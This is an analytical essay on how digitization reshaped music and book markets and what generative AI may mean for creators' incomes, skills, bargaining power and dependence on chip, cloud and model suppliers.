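### The labels kept their share and Spotify took the shop

Three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, control most of the recordings people listen to. There were six such "majors" 25 years earlier. The majors had 76% of UK streams in 2015 and 75% in 2021, even though digital distribution meant that musicians no longer needed a label to press discs and ship them to shops, and companies such as DistroKid and TuneCore now put anyone's music on streaming services for a small fee. The regulator gives each company's share only as a range, and those ranges put the HHI for labels between 1,900 and 2,400, which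 US authorities would call highly concentrated. The figures somewhat overstate the majors' share because they leave out many little-played tracks. The majors' share of revenue from the three largest services fell from 78% in 2017 to 73% in 2021.

The majors lasted because, besides distribution, they had old catalogues, money for advances and marketing departments. Every large streaming service offers nearly all recorded music, so none can easily do without Universal, Sony or Warner. The majors also took small stakes in Spotify around the time of its launch, and Warner sold its stake for $504 million when Spotify went public in 2018.

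Spotify became the new intermediary. In 2021 it had between 50% and 60% of UK streaming revenue, excluding YouTube's main video site. With YouTube included, Spotify, Amazon, Apple and Google together had at least 95%. Recording rights holders receive about 52% of streaming revenue, songwriters and their publishers receive about 15%, and the service keeps roughly a third.

Cheap distribution shifted bargaining power towards musicians most clearly in their contracts with labels. The regulator found that in the majors' new deals for more than one track, the average royalty rose from 19.7% to 23.3% between 2012 and 2021, and the proportion under which the label owned the recordings forever fell from 66% to 26%. Musicians who can release their own music have an alternative if a label's offer is poor. But the number of these deals also fell, from 150 to 110, so part of the improvement may have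 come from labels reserving them for artists with better prospects. The better terms also apply only to the minority of musicians who are offered a deal.

The regulator concluded that weak competition was not the cause of low incomes, because neither labels nor streaming services were making large excess profits that could go to creators. Its evidence on labels is limited. The regulator compared the return on capital at Sony and Warner with a 9% cost of capital, but left out Universal, the largest of the three, because Universal values its assets too differently in its accounts to give a usable figure.

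### What musicians earned

Artists' income from recordings fell, though by less than the labels'. A study for the UK's Intellectual Property Office (2021) applied average royalty rates to the revenue from discs, downloads and streams. It estimated that featured artists and studio producers received £348 million in 2000 and £205 million in 2019, both in 2019 prices, a drop of 41%. The labels' income dropped by 51%, from £1,360 million to £670 million. The artists' share rose from about 20% of the total to 23%, but the total had halved and many more artists were dividing their share. Listeners gained, first through free copying and then through subscriptions, whose price fell by more than 20% after inflation between 2009 and 2021, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Music streaming report published*.

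A musician with 12 million UK streams a year, or a million a month, earns about £12,000 from them. In the 2020 sample, 0.4% of artists reached that level. The major labels say that more than half of their UK artists' streaming income comes from abroad, so an artist's total streaming income may be more than double the UK figure. The average UK artist signed to a major label earned only about £2,000 from UK streaming in 2021, before the label recovered its advances and recording costs.

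The Intellectual Property Office study found no evidence that recorded music had supported large numbers of musicians, even in the 1990s. Its survey of more than 700 musicians found that 47% earned less than £10,000 from all their music in 2019. Median income was £51,816 for those signed to a major label and £12,944 for those who released their own recordings. The gap does not show how much a contract raises income, because labels increasingly sign musicians who already have an audience.

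Musicians made up some of the loss by touring. Performers now get about three quarters of their income from touring, up from around 30% in the 1980s and 1990s, according to press coverage of the economist Alan Krueger's work quoted by The Dangerous Economist (2019). Touring income is very unequal. Of the 10,808 acts that toured in 2017, the 2,500 lowest-earning averaged about $2,500 in ticket sales.

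Concert income had become concentrated well before streaming. *Rockonomics* (Connolly and Krueger, 2005) examined the trend, and Econlib (2007) quotes the figures. The top 1% of artists took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003, and the share of the top 5% rose from 62% to 84%. Econlib calls this the exact opposite of the long tail story, but raises the possibility that the measure misses small acts and that ageing bands with wealthy fans distort it. Napster appeared four years before the end of that period, so file sharing can explain most of the increase only if most of it came in those four years.

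Concert ticket prices rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17%. One of five possible explanations in *The Economics of Real Superstars* (Krueger, 2005) is that bands used to keep tickets cheap because concerts sold albums, and had less reason to once file sharing let fans copy the albums. The stars' share of tickets sold stayed fairly constant, but they could charge more, so concert income became more concentrated without audiences shifting to fewer acts.

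### Books after the Kindle

Book publishing had no equivalent of Napster. Few people read books on a screen, legally or otherwise, until Amazon released its Kindle reader in November 2007 at $399. Four years later the cheapest model cost $79. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the gatekeepers*, estimate that e-books lowered average book prices by 10% to 15% over four years and were worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year to American readers.

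According to the December 2012 draft of the study by Waldfogel and Reimers, the publisher of a $26 hardback in 2010 received $13, paid the author $3.90 and spent $3.25 on printing, storing and shipping. On a $9.99 e-book, the publisher received $6.99, paid the author about $2.25 and had nothing to print. Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, pays authors 70% of the price, less a delivery fee. An author using it could charge about $3.20 and make as much per copy as an author whose publisher charged $9.99, but would also have to pay for editing and a cover.

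The number of new self-published titles in the United States then rose quickly, from about 61,000 in 2006 to about 236,000 in 2011, and the number of e-books among them rose from under 8,000 to 87,000. These counts miss many titles because they come from Bowker, which registers books by ISBN, and Amazon does not require an ISBN for Kindle books.

To measure demand for self-published books, Waldfogel and Reimers identified every title on USA Today's weekly list of 150 bestsellers that had started out self-published. There were none before 2011. By mid-2012 they made up about a tenth of the list and about 30% of its romance titles. About 1,400 different titles appeared on the list in 2011, compared with 1,000 to 1,100 a year in the late 1990s. Faster turnover could produce that increase without any change in how sales divide between large and small sellers, so it is weak evidence that concentration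 fell.

Sales were far more concentrated than places on the bestseller list. Waldfogel and Reimers estimate that the originally self-published books among 2012's bestsellers sold 15.2 million copies up to November. Their table attributes about 13.2 million of those to E L James's *Fifty Shades* trilogy. Nearly nine in ten of the trilogy's copies were printed books, and by then Vintage, part of Random House, was publishing them. Nobody published e-book sales by title, so Waldfogel and Reimers estimated them from bestseller ranks, using a set of known sales that left out anything priced below $5, including many self-published books.

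Self-published authors made a market of their own. Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, cites an analysis by the research firm Enders of the 100 top-selling e-books. The self-published titles cost $2.41 on average, compared with $9.10 for titles from the five biggest publishers, and 65% of the self-published titles were romance or erotica. Enders called it a "significant but separate" market, in which readers buy many books and care more about price than reputation.

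The long tail of less popular titles makes up a larger share of sales in books than in music. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith estimated in 2003 that titles outside the top 100,000 made up about 40% of book sales in 2000, and that access to them was worth up to $1.03 billion a year to consumers. Aguiar and Waldfogel found that tracks outside the top 100,000 made up less than 5% of digital music sales. A service that lists everything therefore doesn't lead to large sales of obscure titles in every market. Part of the difference may be that a reader who wants a book on beekeeping has few substitutes for it, while most listeners can be happy with something already popular.

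### Amazon's terms

Amazon, which owned the shop, the reading device and the self-publishing service, gained the most control over authors. It had about 30% of American book retailing by mid-2012, after the Borders chain went bankrupt. That October, Penguin and Random House announced their merger, and the New York Times reported that publishers were worried about the leverage of internet retailers, especially Amazon. Concentration in retailing thus gave publishers a reason to merge.

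Self-publishing also benefited authors who stayed with publishers, because it gave them an alternative. Peukert and Reimers (2018), in *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, examined more than 90,000 licence deals between authors and publishers from 2002 to 2015, comparing different types of book as self-publishing spread. Authors got better terms, and the fees publishers agreed in advance predicted sales more accurately. This matches what happened to recording contracts, but the evidence for publishing is stronger because comparing types of book controls for changes that affected the whole industry.

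Authors who published through Amazon had no such room to negotiate, because a novelist, unlike a major label, has no large catalogue to withdraw. In 2014 the company launched Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow as many of the included e-books as they like. Amazon sets the size of the authors' fund each month and, since 2015, has divided it according to pages read. Self-published authors who join must agree not to sell the e-book anywhere else. *From publishers to self-publishing* predicts that authors will keep more of the industry's surplus, but finds that an oversupply of books has made it harder for readers to search and for authors to compete.

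### What carries over to AI

Generative AI is likely to bring in many new creators, as earlier digital technology did. The number of musicians doubled while music revenue was well below its peak, and self-published titles nearly quadrupled in five years, so people evidently make creative work for reasons besides income. A surge of AI-assisted books or songs is therefore poor evidence that their creators earn much. In music, the top 1% of artists had the same share of streams after 200,000 more artists joined.

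Control of the audience carries over to AI more directly, because the same companies still have it. Someone who makes an album or a novel with AI still sells it mainly through Spotify, YouTube or Amazon. Thousands of record shops and bookshops competed to sell creative work when digitization began, but only a handful of companies did by the time generative AI arrived.

The early effects of a new technology can also be a poor guide to its later ones. UK recorded music revenue fell for about 14 years before streaming reversed the decline. Waldfogel and Reimers make this point about the four years between Napster and iTunes, when the harm to revenue was visible and the benefits were not. AI image and text generators reached the general public only in 2022, so their early effects may mislead too.

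The most important difference from AI is that digital technology made copying and delivery almost free and recording cheap, but did not lower the cost of writing the song or the book. Waldfogel and Reimers estimated that cost for a novel from the output of Stephen King, who publishes about two a year. Six months' work at the federal minimum wage comes to about $7,250, and that is for an unusually fast writer. Because the Kindle did not reduce this cost, the number of new books could grow only about as fast as the number of people writing them or publishing old manuscripts. With AI, one person can publish hundreds of books, so the number of works and the number of people earning from them no longer have to rise together, as they did under digitization.

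AI may also weaken creators' bargaining power. Self-publishing and cheap distribution improved contracts because they gave creators an alternative to publishers and labels, which still needed creators. AI gives both sides an alternative. A novelist can do without some of a publisher's services, but a company that used to commission illustrations or background music can do without the illustrator or composer. Who gains depends on who was harder to replace to begin with, so the better terms authors and musicians won before 2022 are not a reliable guide for freelancers whose clients only need adequate work.

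Rights holders may not recover from generative AI as they did from file sharing. Napster's users copied particular recordings, and streaming could turn that copying into income because a service can count each recording's plays and pay its owner. Developers train AI models on existing works, but a new song from a model usually contains no identifiable recording to count. Owners can license their works for training or sue over it, but neither provides the per-play accounting that rebuilt the labels' revenue.

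When recordings stopped earning them much, musicians could also raise ticket prices and play more concerts, and the most popular earned a lot this way. Live bands are still hard to replace with software. Illustrators, translators and writers of stock music have no equivalent source of income, since most of what they sell is work that AI can imitate.

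## What generative tools let newcomers make

Generative models that can replace illustrators can also make covers for novelists who could never have hired one. BookBub, a company that promotes books to readers, surveyed 1,229 authors, most of them self-published. One respondent would rather pay people for images and editing but does not yet earn enough. The democratization thesis is strongest for authors like this one, who would have a worse cover or none without AI.

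### Skills, costs and delays

Much of what writers save with AI comes from tasks other than drafting. Authors in BookBub's survey use it to write blurbs at the length each shop requires, keep track of characters across a long series and write social media posts. One author who used to spend hours inventing names now needs a few minutes. Some have AI produce a first draft, which they then rewrite.

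Music tools can stand in for missing performers. Hypebot (2025), reporting a survey by the music software company LANDR, quotes a musician who sings badly and uses a generated voice instead, and another who treats AI as a band of session players. Other tools split a finished recording into vocals, drums and other parts, a process called stem separation.

In film and television, UC Davis suggests that a novice can draft a good screenplay in half the time, and that small teams can make productions that used to need specialist training and expensive equipment. Both claims are expectations rather than measurements. *We can cut production costs by 95%* (Dean, 2026) gives the boldest figure, from an interview with Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of Flow Studio, the AI visual-effects software that Autodesk sells. A 95% cut would bring a $200 million film down to $10 million, still far more than most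 newcomers can raise. If visual effects took 30% of a budget, making them free would save only 30%. To reach 95%, AI would also have to replace most of the sets, crew and performances.

Prices for text are better documented. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares the costs of producing a 100,000-word manuscript. At the rates paid in the study, a professionally trained writer would earn $25,000. A prompted model produces that much text for about $3. Fine-tuning the model, here by training it further on one author's complete works, brings the total to between $25 and $276, with a median of $81.

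These prices cover raw text, which someone still has to turn into a book. The last row of the table assumes this takes 200 hours at $25 an hour. The last column assumes the author keeps $2.25 a copy, roughly what Amazon pays on a $3.20 e-book.

| Way of getting 100,000 words | Cost | Copies needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writer | $25,000 | about 11,100 |
| Prompted model, raw text | $3 | 2 |
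| Fine-tuned model, raw text | $81 | 36 |
| Fine-tuned model plus 200 hours of editing | $5,081 | about 2,260 |

Nearly all the cost in the last row is human time, so the saving depends on how much care the author takes. Most newcomers would otherwise have written the book themselves, so the $25,000 is the wrong comparison for them. If a draft takes 1,000 hours to write by hand, editing an AI draft for 200 hours saves 800. The saved time matters most to people who cannot take six months off work.

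### Weak and strong creators with the same tool

Much of the argument about skill began with a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who gave some of their 293 writers story ideas generated by GPT-4. Raters found the assisted stories more creative, and the weakest writers gained the most. *What Makes Creation Human?* uses this result to argue that AI lets more people produce creative work.

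Later work supports a modest average gain. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than people without it (measured by Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average assisted person scores higher than about 61% of the unassisted group. Many of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they may understate what current models add.

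An average gain does not show whether the gap between people narrows. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave the same image generator to 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years' experience, and to 49 other people matched for education and language. Participants first tried to copy a reference image, then to make one as different from it as possible. Another AI model scored each result's similarity to the reference from −1 to 1.

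The artists did better at both tasks, but only by 0.03 and 0.02 points. These small differences suggest that the generator removed most of the artists' advantage, although the experiment had no drawing test for comparison. The rules also gave the artists little room to use their skill, since they limited each prompt to 30 words and two minutes. GPT-4o, writing prompts without human help, matched the artists at copying and beat their average on the other task, though people made the best individual images. Such a tool brings newcomers closer to professionals, but clients can also use it without hiring either.

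On a popular Chinese platform, however, the most-watched creators of music videos gained the audience after adopting AI, even though they made fewer videos and the least-watched made more. Views of their videos made without AI rose too. Miller's *How Does GenAI Influence Creators?* describes the study, in which Jiaming Jiang, Kannan Srinivasan and Yan Huang ranked creators by their views before adopting AI and used a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate its effect. The least-watched creators adopted AI fastest at first, but their adoption rate then fell while that of the most-watched rose.

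AI narrowed the gap in output but widened the gap in viewing. Laboratory raters judge one piece of work without knowing who made it, whereas platform viewers also follow people they already know, as Adler's account of stardom would predict. The platform result is less secure than an experimental one because creators chose whether to adopt AI, and some popular creators may have adopted it when their audience was already growing.

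### Blind tests against trained writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether readers prefer professional writing when they don't know who wrote it. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per excerpt of up to 450 words, written in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

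The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, for quality and for closeness to the author's style. No writer judged their own work. The paper reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two texts, if readers pick AI with probability p, the odds ratio is

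OR = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the AI text 27% of the time, so it does not indicate near-total rejection. The table converts all the results to percentages this way.

| Share of choices that went to the AI text | Trained writers, quality | Trained writers, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
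| Fine-tuned models | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

Trained writers preferred professionals' work to prose from AI models that had not been fine-tuned, but general readers slightly preferred the AI prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose. In a separate New York Times quiz with more than 86,000 participants, 54% preferred AI passages to human ones.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons judges gave for their choices. General readers mostly praised clarity, flow and ease of reading, while the trained writers looked at narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. In interviews, many writers said they had lost confidence in their judgement after learning that they had chosen AI text. The study reports that experts preferred human work in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI work in 62% afterwards. These figures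 are consistent with the table if each case is the majority verdict of the three experts who read each pair.

General readers also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.12 when judging quality after the AI was fine-tuned, against 0.67 for the trained writers. Their preference for AI is therefore an average of very different tastes. The test also favoured AI because the human writers had to imitate somebody else's voice instead of using their own. A 450-word excerpt cannot show whether a model can sustain a plot for 300 pages, and readers might choose differently if a label told them which text was AI.

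The cheapest result matters most to a newcomer. For about $3, a newcomer can generate a novel's length of the kind of prose that general readers, judging short samples, slightly preferred to a trained writer's work. Every other newcomer and every publisher can do the same. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case that 13 authors brought over AI training, Judge Vince Chhabria expected AI books to do little harm to famous authors but thought they might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think famous authors are vulnerable too, because readers liked the imitations of distinctive voices.

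### Better work that is more alike

Works that resemble one another are easy to replace, so a loss of variety also reduces their makers' bargaining power. Holzner and colleagues found that people using AI produced less diverse ideas (g = −0.86), an effect about three times the size of the gain in creativity. Doshi and Hauser had already found that AI-assisted stories were more alike. Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee, in which artists produced more after adopting image generators. Their most novel subjects became more novel, while their average subject became less novel.

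*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured creativity and diversity in short stories that chains of contributors planned, wrote, reviewed and revised. Its data covered 333 people and 427 stories. Independent raters gave all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and all-human stories 4.35. The human stories were more diverse, scoring 0.53 against 0.19 for the AI stories on a measure defined as one minus the average similarity in meaning between stories written to the same prompt. Two of the AI chains independently wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as consolation for a lost daughter. Human contributors often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated what was already there.

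Li and colleagues then placed one person in an otherwise automated chain. A human planner increased diversity without lowering the creativity score, and the gain lasted through the later AI stages. A human reviser also increased diversity but lowered the score, and humans who only wrote or reviewed made less difference. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023, so the size of the gap may differ with newer models.

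*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) also found that it mattered when writers used AI. In this preregistered experiment, native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more variety. Using AI to generate ideas reduced variety for everyone, and the non-native speakers' advantage was no longer detectable. Using AI to refine the writers' own ideas preserved that advantage. AI-generated ideas also raised individual ratings, so each writer had a reason to use them even though they made the group's work more alike. The exception was when non-native speakers worked on ideas with AI in their own language, which improved both ratings and variety.

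Other experiments suggest that the loss of diversity comes partly from everyone using the same assistant. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), diversity fell as more people adopted one AI agent, and agents that behaved differently preserved more of it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas, and the resulting stories were as varied as those by unaided writers.

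*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found that mixed networks of people and AI ended with more varied stories than human-only or AI-only networks. But it compared words, so the same plot told in different words would count as variety. That may partly explain why its findings conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who compared meanings. Few people selling AI-assisted work are likely to set up ten personas, so the results for a single shared assistant are probably closer to ordinary use.

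### Who uses the tools

Estimates of how many creators use AI range from about 15% to 87%, mostly because the surveys asked different groups of people. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) recruited artists mainly through social media and verified them through portfolios. They warn that their invitation, which mentioned effects on the workplace, may have attracted people with strong negative views. Surveys by companies that sell AI tools, including one by Adobe that Woodbridge and O'Hare cite, are at the other extreme.

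ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) compiles the figures for LANDR and for the collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters. Water & Music's *Tools, not tricks* (2026) reports a survey for the music app Moises, which recruited about 80% of the respondents. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* mostly covers traditionally published writers. The table also includes BookBub's survey.

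| Group | Respondents | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional visual artists | 378 | about 15% |
| UK novelists | 258 | 33% |
| Spanish society members | 1,257 | 34% |
| Australian and New Zealand society members | 4,274 | 38% |
| Mostly self-published authors | 1,229 | 45% |
| Finnish society members | 1,108 | 47% |
| Musicians, mostly recruited by Moises | 1,525 | 67% |
| Creators in Adobe's eight-country survey | 16,000 | 86% |
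| LANDR users | 1,241 | 87% |

A reasonable estimate is that a third to a half of working writers and musicians use generative AI, but they use it for very different things. UK novelists mainly use it to look up information, and only about 8% use it to edit text they wrote without AI. Among the musicians in Water & Music's sample, 71% used stem separation and 24% generated whole songs.

Professionals in that sample were more likely than hobbyists to use AI (78% to 60%) and twice as likely to spend $50 or more a month on it. The pattern was reversed for song generators in LANDR's survey, where 51% of beginners used them, compared with about a quarter of professionals. Professionals mostly use AI to speed up parts of a job they already know, while beginners are more likely to use it for skills they lack. Not all beginners are enthusiastic about AI. In a survey by the music software company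 Muse Group, musicians aged 18 to 24 were the most opposed to AI features of any age group, at 28%.

Established creators may hold back from using AI because clients punish it. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone they caught. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of creatives used AI, with higher rates among those who could "afford to take the risk".

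These surveys can't count the people who started selling creative work because of AI. Collecting societies survey their own members, and 72% of the authors BookBub surveyed had published their first book before 2020, while only 4% had done so in the year before the survey. Evidence about the newest entrants has to come from the works, as in Reimers and Waldfogel's count of new books.

### The argument over "democratize"

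Critics accept that more people can use these tools but object to calling that democracy. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that the word suggests that communities control the technology or help design it, when companies mean only that many customers can use it. Large models take so much money, energy and organization to build that users can only lease access while the owner keeps control. The paper allows that small, specialized systems might be different. Open-weight releases also give users more control over larger models.

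The rules set by a tool's owner can also limit what a newcomer makes. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) cites research in which queer artists struggled with models that were relentlessly positive and avoided sexuality. *What Makes Creation Human?* adds that users may hand over the ideas, integration and revision along with the labour, and so finish a work they did not direct.

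Access to generative tools also doesn't bring customers. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) studied freelancers who used AI to learn new skills and found that they had no credible way to show clients these skills, which it calls "invisible competencies". Freelancers who learn from a chatbot instead of colleagues don't gain people who can vouch for their work, so existing inequalities in getting hired persist.

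Defenders of the word reply that publishing, recording and film were closed to most people too. Few musicians owned the studio they recorded in, and many had to sign over their recordings to get a label's money. A monthly subscription that leaves the musician free to sell the result can be a better deal. In the Adobe survey, 81% of creators said AI let them make things they otherwise could not have made, and 76% of users said it had helped their business or brand grow.

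This reply is convincing about making work, where the experiments and prices also support it, but weaker on income. Adobe sells the tools, and the growth that users report may owe little to AI. Woodbridge and O'Hare also cite a survey in which music creators who used AI reported higher earnings than non-users, but musicians who already earn more can more easily pay for the tools.

AI may also close some of the older routes into creative work. Television writers have often started as assistants taking notes in the writers' room, then become staff writers and learned production on set. UC Davis warns that studios using AI may hire smaller writing staffs and offer fewer of these jobs. An outsider could then write a script more easily than before, but would have fewer paid jobs in which to learn how to turn it into a series.

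## Who owns the computing power and the models

The companies whose tools let newcomers make covers, songs and films can also raise the price of those tools, restrict them or withdraw them. An illustrator who pays $20 a month for an image generator deals only with the company that runs it. That company may use its own model, as Midjourney does, or other developers' models, as the design service Canva does with Stable Diffusion. The model's developer owns data centres or rents them from a cloud provider, and the data centres' owner buys chips, most often from Nvidia.

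Suppose an illustrator's subscription is $20, of which the tool maker pays $8 to a model developer. The developer pays $4 to a cloud provider, which spends $2 of that on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it would keep about $1.50 after the cost of making them. The split is invented, but it shows how Nvidia could dominate the chip market and still have little effect on the illustrator's costs. If Nvidia doubled its prices and every company passed on the increase, the subscription would rise from $20 to $22.

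### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. In the previous quarter, which ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion in revenue from data centres. Its gross margin was 75%, meaning it kept $75 of every $100 in sales after manufacturing costs. After research and other running costs, its operating income was $64.0 billion, two thirds of its $96.2 billion revenue. Companies rarely keep that share unless customers have few good alternatives, although Google and Amazon now design chips for their own data centres.

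Cloud computing is less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, using data from Synergy Research Group. Amazon remained the largest provider, but its share fell three percentage points over the year, while Google's rose three.

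That figure does not necessarily mean that their share has risen. For the last quarter of 2025, TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives the three companies shares of 28%, 21% and 14%, or 63% together. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025* gives 68%, probably for a narrower set of services. Using the lower figures, the three companies contribute 1,421 points to the HHI. The other providers are too small to add much, so US authorities would call the market moderately concentrated.

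New providers can enter the market. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years, and Anthropic and SpaceX joined Synergy's top ten in late 2026. But CoreWeave's $1.5 billion was little more than 1% of the market at the time. Existing customers also rarely leave. The Competition and Markets Authority found in its 2025 cloud investigation that fewer than 1% of UK customers switched provider each year. Illustrators can change tools more easily, since they can try another image generator within hours.

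### Why few companies train leading models

Training a model costs the same whether it goes on to make a thousand images or a billion. If training costs F, generating one image costs c and the developer sells Q images, the average cost of an image is

AC = F/Q + c

The table assumes that c is one cent.

| Images sold | Average cost if training costs $100 million | Average cost if training costs $1 million |
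|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1.01 | $0.02 |
| 1 billion | $0.11 | $0.011 |
| 10 billion | $0.02 | $0.0101 |

When training is expensive, a developer that sells 1 billion images must charge more than five times as much per image to break even as a rival that sells 10 billion. When training is cheap, the difference is less than a tenth of a cent. Price competition makes expensive training even harder to pay for. Two developers with equally good models can undercut each other until the price is close to one cent per image, and neither recovers its training cost. Such a market tends to end up with a few developers, or with developers whose owners cover the losses with money from other businesses.

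Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the GPT-4 language model, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, said that training the first Stable Diffusion image model, released in 2022, cost about $600,000. Developers of image models therefore needed far less money to enter the market than developers of leading text models, though newer image and video models cost more than Stable Diffusion.

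Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers of language models but expect economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration. Economies of scope arise because one model can write, translate and program, so a single training run can serve many markets. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one supplier, and that developers could combine with companies elsewhere in the AI supply chain. In a 2024 paper on AI models, the Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, and warned that companies controlling critical inputs might restrict rivals' access to them.

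The number of companies that can compete differs by medium. In November 2026, models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places in a general ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Leading video models come from more companies. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that when OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video generator, the best version ranked 19th in Artificial Analysis's video ranking, well behind models by ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Developers of image models include Google, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and the German company Black Forest Labs. In music, Suno and Udio compete with Google and the voice company ElevenLabs. These lists indicate how many developers can make a good model, but not how sales divide among them.

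Investors expect some of the specialists to do very well. They valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and have since raised that to $5.4 billion, despite record labels' lawsuits over its training data. Black Forest Labs reached $3.25 billion in December 2025. To return 10% a year on $5.4 billion, Suno would eventually need annual profits of $540 million, equal to all the revenue from 4.5 million subscribers paying $10 a month for a year. Its valuation therefore reflects expected future profit and isn't evidence of present power. It is also small compared with the layers below, where Nvidia's operating income in a single quarter was nearly 12 times Suno's valuation.

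### Open-weight models and falling prices

Creators can avoid a developer's fees by running an open-weight model. Alibaba published its Wan 2.1 video models in 2025 for anyone to download, and the smallest runs on a home computer with about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. On a high-end gaming card, it takes around four minutes to make a five-second clip, at a resolution well below a modern television's. A creator who has downloaded such a model can keep using it even if the developer goes out of business or changes its terms.

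Developers still decide whether to release the weights of future models. Alibaba launched a later version, Wan 2.5, only as a paid service. Black Forest Labs has released the weights of some image models under licences that restrict commercial use, so anyone who sells the results needs to check the terms. A creator who stops paying a model developer and runs an open-weight model instead has to buy a graphics card, probably one with an Nvidia chip, or rent one from a cloud provider. Open-weight models therefore reduce the power of model developers more than that of chip makers.

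Prices have fallen quickly for all kinds of models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $20 this year would cost $1.54 next year and 12 cents the year after. The estimate comes from tests such as answering science questions, and the cost of video may fall more slowly. Creators also tend to switch to newer models. If clients expect the quality of the latest model, an illustrator may keep paying $20 a month for better images.

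### What a supplier can charge

The most a tool maker can charge depends on what its customers would do without it. Suppose that using a tool is worth v to an illustrator, that the best rival is worth v_r and costs f_r, and that switching costs s. The illustrator will stay as long as the fee, f, satisfies

f ≤ f_r + (v − v_r) + s

The maker of an AI tool that saves a user $500 worth of time a month can charge up to $500 a month if it has no rival. If a rival tool saves $470 worth of time and costs $20, and switching costs the equivalent of $5 a month, the maker can charge at most $55. An open-weight model that works nearly as well limits the price in the same way. So the price depends less on concentration in models alone than on how close the next best model is.

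Competition between models gives no such protection when the price of computing rises. If cloud providers charge more, the rival's costs rise too, and f_r rises with them. But as long as computing accounts for only a few dollars of a $20 subscription, the increase would cost most creators little. It would matter more to film-makers who generate hours of video.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a less favourable case, in which AI replaces workers and its suppliers have market power. The suppliers' fees absorb part of the saving, so consumers gain less from lower prices while workers still lose their jobs. The evidence so far suggests that fees for creative tools are not high. Several developers have similar models, and subscriptions cost little compared with the working time they save.

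However, low fees do not ensure that creators keep the savings. If every illustrator can finish a commission in half the time, clients can ask for lower prices, as they could with the interchangeable musicians in the earlier album example. Clients can also use the same tools themselves. If a monopolist charged $500 a month, many small businesses would still hire illustrators, but when competing developers charge $20, it is easy to do without one. Competition among developers can therefore be worse than monopoly for people whose work AI replaces.

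More competition doesn't guarantee more variety. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) examines tool makers that each choose one model to offer. In its example, there are two equal groups of users. One model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while another scores 0.85 and 0.80. Two competing tool makers each offer a different model, each group uses the tool that suits it better, and average quality is 0.85. When a third model that suits both groups fairly well arrives, both tool makers adopt it, and average quality falls to 0.84.

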